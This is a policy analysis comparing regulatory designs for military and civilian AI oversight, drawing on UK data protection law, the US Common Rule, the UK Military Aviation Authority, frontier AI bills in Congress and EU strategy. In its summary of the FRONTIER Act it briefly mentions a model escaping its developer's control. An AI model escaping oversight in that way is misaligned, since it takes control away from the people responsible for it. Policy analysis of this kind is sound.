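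The 2018 Act has one part for general processing, another for law enforcement and a third for the intelligence agencies. The Information Commissioner supervises all three, although a 2025 law replaces that official with a commission. Even the intelligence part restricts significant decisions about a person that rely on automated processing alone, and it lets people ask for the reasoning behind results that an agency has applied to them. The agencies can disregard both rules where national security requires it. A minister's certificate is conclusive evidence of that need, though people directly affected can challenge it before a tribunal.

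The armed forces come under the general part, but with a defence exemption. Where defence purposes require it, the Ministry of Defence can set aside most of the data protection principles, people's rights over their data, and some of the regulator's powers. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

The regulator has fined the ministry at least once. In 2023 it imposed a £350,000 fine for exposing the email addresses of 265 Afghans who were trying to leave after the Taliban took power. It had reduced the fine from £1 million, partly because fining a public body takes money from public services. The regulator took no further action over a much larger leak in 2022, when an official mistakenly sent out a spreadsheet with the details of about 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A court order kept that leak secret until July 2025, though the regulator had known about it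 in confidence. Civil liberties groups criticised the regulator for accepting too much from the ministry.

The regulator has had more success against a military supplier that claimed to be outside its jurisdiction. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI £7.5 million for collecting British people's photographs without their knowledge. Clearview argued that British law did not apply because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. One tribunal agreed, but a higher one rejected the argument in October 2025. A regulator with a broad remit can evidently pursue a private company even when it works for governments.

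Separate parts also allow forum shopping. The 2025 law lets a minister move police work into the intelligence part when the police carry it out jointly with an intelligence agency. The same regulator would still supervise the work, but under looser rules.

Data protection is an imperfect model for overseeing AI influence. Leaking a spreadsheet is much the same wrong whether a ministry or a hospital does it, but recommending an air strike has no close civilian equivalent. The defence exemption would probably apply to much of this anyway. A list of buildings to attack might also contain little personal data, even though a wrong entry could lead to the deaths of everyone inside a building. The British example shows that one civilian regulator can supervise security agencies and fine a defence ministry, but not that it can investigate a classified military decision well.

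### The US Common Rule

The Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research, is the best US example of a common standard with separate enforcers. It grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, and a national commission set out the main principles in 1979. In 1991, 15 federal departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, put the same text into their own regulations.

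A review board must approve most research on people before it begins. The board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants give informed consent. Each department enforces these requirements for research that it conducts or funds, and can add to them. The Pentagon, for example, forbids officers from pressuring subordinates to take part.

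The rule has lasted for 35 years without a central regulator, but changing it is slow because so many departments have to agree. The government published its first ideas for a major revision in 2011, finished the revision in 2017 and required general compliance in 2019. An AI standard that took eight years to revise would soon be out of date, so a common minimum would have to state lasting duties, such as disclosing known faults, and leave technical details to each regulator.

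The Common Rule also has an exception of the kind critics of military AI would fear. Since the revision, its definition of research has excluded "authorized operational activities" that support defence or intelligence missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify. The Pentagon could therefore treat a volunteer experiment with a targeting tool as research, but the tool's use in war as an operation.

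A related rule shows how legislators can make exceptions harder to obtain. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration let the military give troops drugs without their informed consent, even though the agency had not approved the drugs for that use. Congress later allowed only the president to grant such waivers. Requiring the president's approval doesn't ensure that a waiver is wise, but it does let voters know who is responsible.

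The Common Rule has a gap on the civilian side too. In 2012 Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts appeared in the feeds of almost 690,000 people to see whether this affected what they posted, and it had a slight effect. Facebook did not ask for their specific consent, and the rule did not apply because a private company ran the experiment for its own purposes. A common standard would have to bind companies directly, because one that depended on federal funding would miss most commercial AI influence.

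The analogy fails mainly on consent, because a person near a target cannot refuse or leave, as a research participant can. Review boards also examine one planned study at a time, often over several weeks. That resembles approving a targeting system before an army uses it, but not checking hundreds of recommendations a day.

### The UK Military Aviation Authority

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, reviewed the crash for the government. His 2009 report found that an earlier safety assessment, which the Ministry of Defence had commissioned from the manufacturer, BAE Systems, should have revealed the danger. The assessment failed partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. He also blamed years of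 cost cutting and reorganisation.

The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, following a recommendation for an independent regulator. The authority writes airworthiness rules, approves contractors, certifies aircraft and audits the units that fly them. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are personally responsible for the risk to life from their aircraft. The authority is part of the ministry but separate from the commanders who fly aircraft and the officials who buy them. Civilian aircraft have their own regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, so this arrangement is close to separate regimes that share information.

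Separate military regulators can borrow civilian standards. European countries have drawn up military airworthiness requirements modelled on the EU's civil aviation rules, and each country decides whether to adopt them. An army could likewise base its own rules on the AI Act's human oversight duties, without giving a civilian regulator any authority over it.

The authority's effect on safety is hard to measure because fatal military crashes are rare enough that a few good years prove little. They do still happen. In 2018 a Red Arrows jet crashed in Wales, killing an engineer, and the ministry published the official inquiry's findings the next year. The Pentagon has not published comparable findings on the Minab school strike. But British government bodies generally cannot be prosecuted for safety offences, so the system relies on inspections, restrictions on flying and the risk to duty holders'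 careers.

An army could appoint an officer as duty holder for a targeting system, responsible for its error rate and the pace of human review. An internal regulator would already have security clearances and know how the army works. It could visit a headquarters during an operation, which a civilian agency might find difficult.

The comparison is too optimistic because air forces have a stronger incentive to prevent crashes than targeting errors. Crashes kill an air force's own crews, destroy expensive aircraft and leave wreckage for investigators, which targeting errors rarely do. The Military Aviation Authority also regulates whether aircraft are safe to fly, not whom they attack. An internal AI regulator would therefore need outside reviewers and a duty to investigate reports from people near the target, both of which are less necessary for airworthiness.

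### The bills in Congress

Three major bills to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models) were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would probably affect the models that armies buy much more than how armies use them.

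Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have a Commerce Department official write the rules and licensed private organisations assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Disobeying such an order could cost $10 million a day.

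The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

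The Minab strike killed more than 50 people, but this definition would not cover it, because a person approved the attack and Maven neither escaped control nor helped anyone build a weapon. Even without the exclusion for federal activity, the bill would therefore not cover the main risk of AI advice to commanders, which is that people act on it. Nor would it cover most consumer persuasion. A contractor that builds targeting software around someone else's model would usually not count as a frontier developer.

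An order to halt a model could still affect an army. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also apply to models that a developer later trained in substantial part from the halted one, which could include a military version. The original FRONTIER Act thus gives a civilian official some indirect power over military AI while leaving military decisions alone. Trahan has since introduced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

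Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. They also report that the SI Force, a White House task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The director of national intelligence leads the task force, so a security official already has considerable influence over the oversight of commercial models.

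Schiff wrote a separate bill for the Pentagon, the HALO Act, which would require it to review a weapon again after any material change to the weapon's AI. Staff could report misuse anonymously, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff. Schiff thus chose separate rules for releasing models and for using them in war. But the HALO Act covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so headquarters software such as Maven could again be outside both bills.

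The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists national security among the things unchecked AI threatens, but does not mention military use. The evaluators might find faults in a model before the developer adapted it for the Pentagon, which would benefit the army. But they would not necessarily see the military version, and they would have no obvious role in testing it with targeting officers.

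*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document, proposes something closer to a common minimum. Under its proposal, civilian, defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write one scale of AI hazards and set the safeguards required at each level, much as the government already grades nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also need independent testing before use, and contractors would have to tell the government about known risks. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability, which might narrow the legal protection that military contractors now have.

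This design shares rules on models and adds separate duties for military use. However, its hazard scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation or bad advice. The examiners would also stay out of content moderation and business decisions. That limit would ease fears that security agencies would control speech, but it would leave AI influence largely to other laws. All these proposals address dangers other than AI influence, so a legislature that wanted a common standard on influence would have to add one.

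### The EU's Apply AI strategy

The EU separates military from civilian AI in the AI Act but combines them when it promotes AI adoption. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 lists defence, security and space as one priority sector, alongside others such as healthcare, energy and farming.

The Commission can encourage a company to sell AI to both hospitals and armies without legal contradiction, because helping companies develop AI does not require the power to regulate how an army uses it. But doing so weakens the claim that the two settings are too different for a single institution to consider together. The Commission could also ask that company to disclose known faults to both buyers, for example as a condition of funding, although this would bind only the companies that took the money.

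### Comparing the designs

Judging by the precedents, exemptions seem to matter more than the formal choice between one regulator and two. Britain's single data regulator has weak control over defence because of the defence exemption, and the Common Rule gives the Pentagon a similar way to avoid oversight. An internal regulator such as the Military Aviation Authority has less of this problem because officers are less likely to see it as an intruder, but it depends on the ministry it regulates.

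A single regulator with one rulebook would have the widest reach if legislators exempted nothing, which is unlikely. Two rulebooks would be easier to write well than one. Separate regulators with common minimum standards would have less reach but know each setting better, and they would need an outsider to check that the military regulator did its job. Separate regimes are the easiest to achieve because they already exist, though often without a duty to share information. The ratings in the table are judgments and assume a country with an effective legislature and courts.

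| Design | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Coverage of gaps | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator, one rulebook | Pools scarce specialists, but few understand both war and consumer markets | Difficult: many staff would need clearances | High from the army, but one set of dismissals could disable all oversight | Widest on paper, if there is no military exemption | Very low, and the EU treaties stand in the way |
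| One regulator, two rulebooks | Pools specialists and lets them concentrate on one setting | Manageable with a cleared unit, if the army cooperates | High from the army, with the same risk of dismissals | Good, except for exemptions and work that agencies move to the looser part | Moderate in Britain, low in the EU and the United States |
| Separate regulators, common minimum | Strong in each setting; a shared laboratory would avoid duplication | Good: the military regulator already has access | Uncertain for the army, unless outsiders review its regulator | Good for problems the minimum names, poor for others | Moderate, since each side keeps its own enforcer |
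| Separate regimes that share information | Strong in each setting, but with duplicated work on models | Easiest to protect, and easiest to abuse | Weak if the army mainly checks itself | Poor when systems or campaigns cross between settings | High, because it is closest to current practice |
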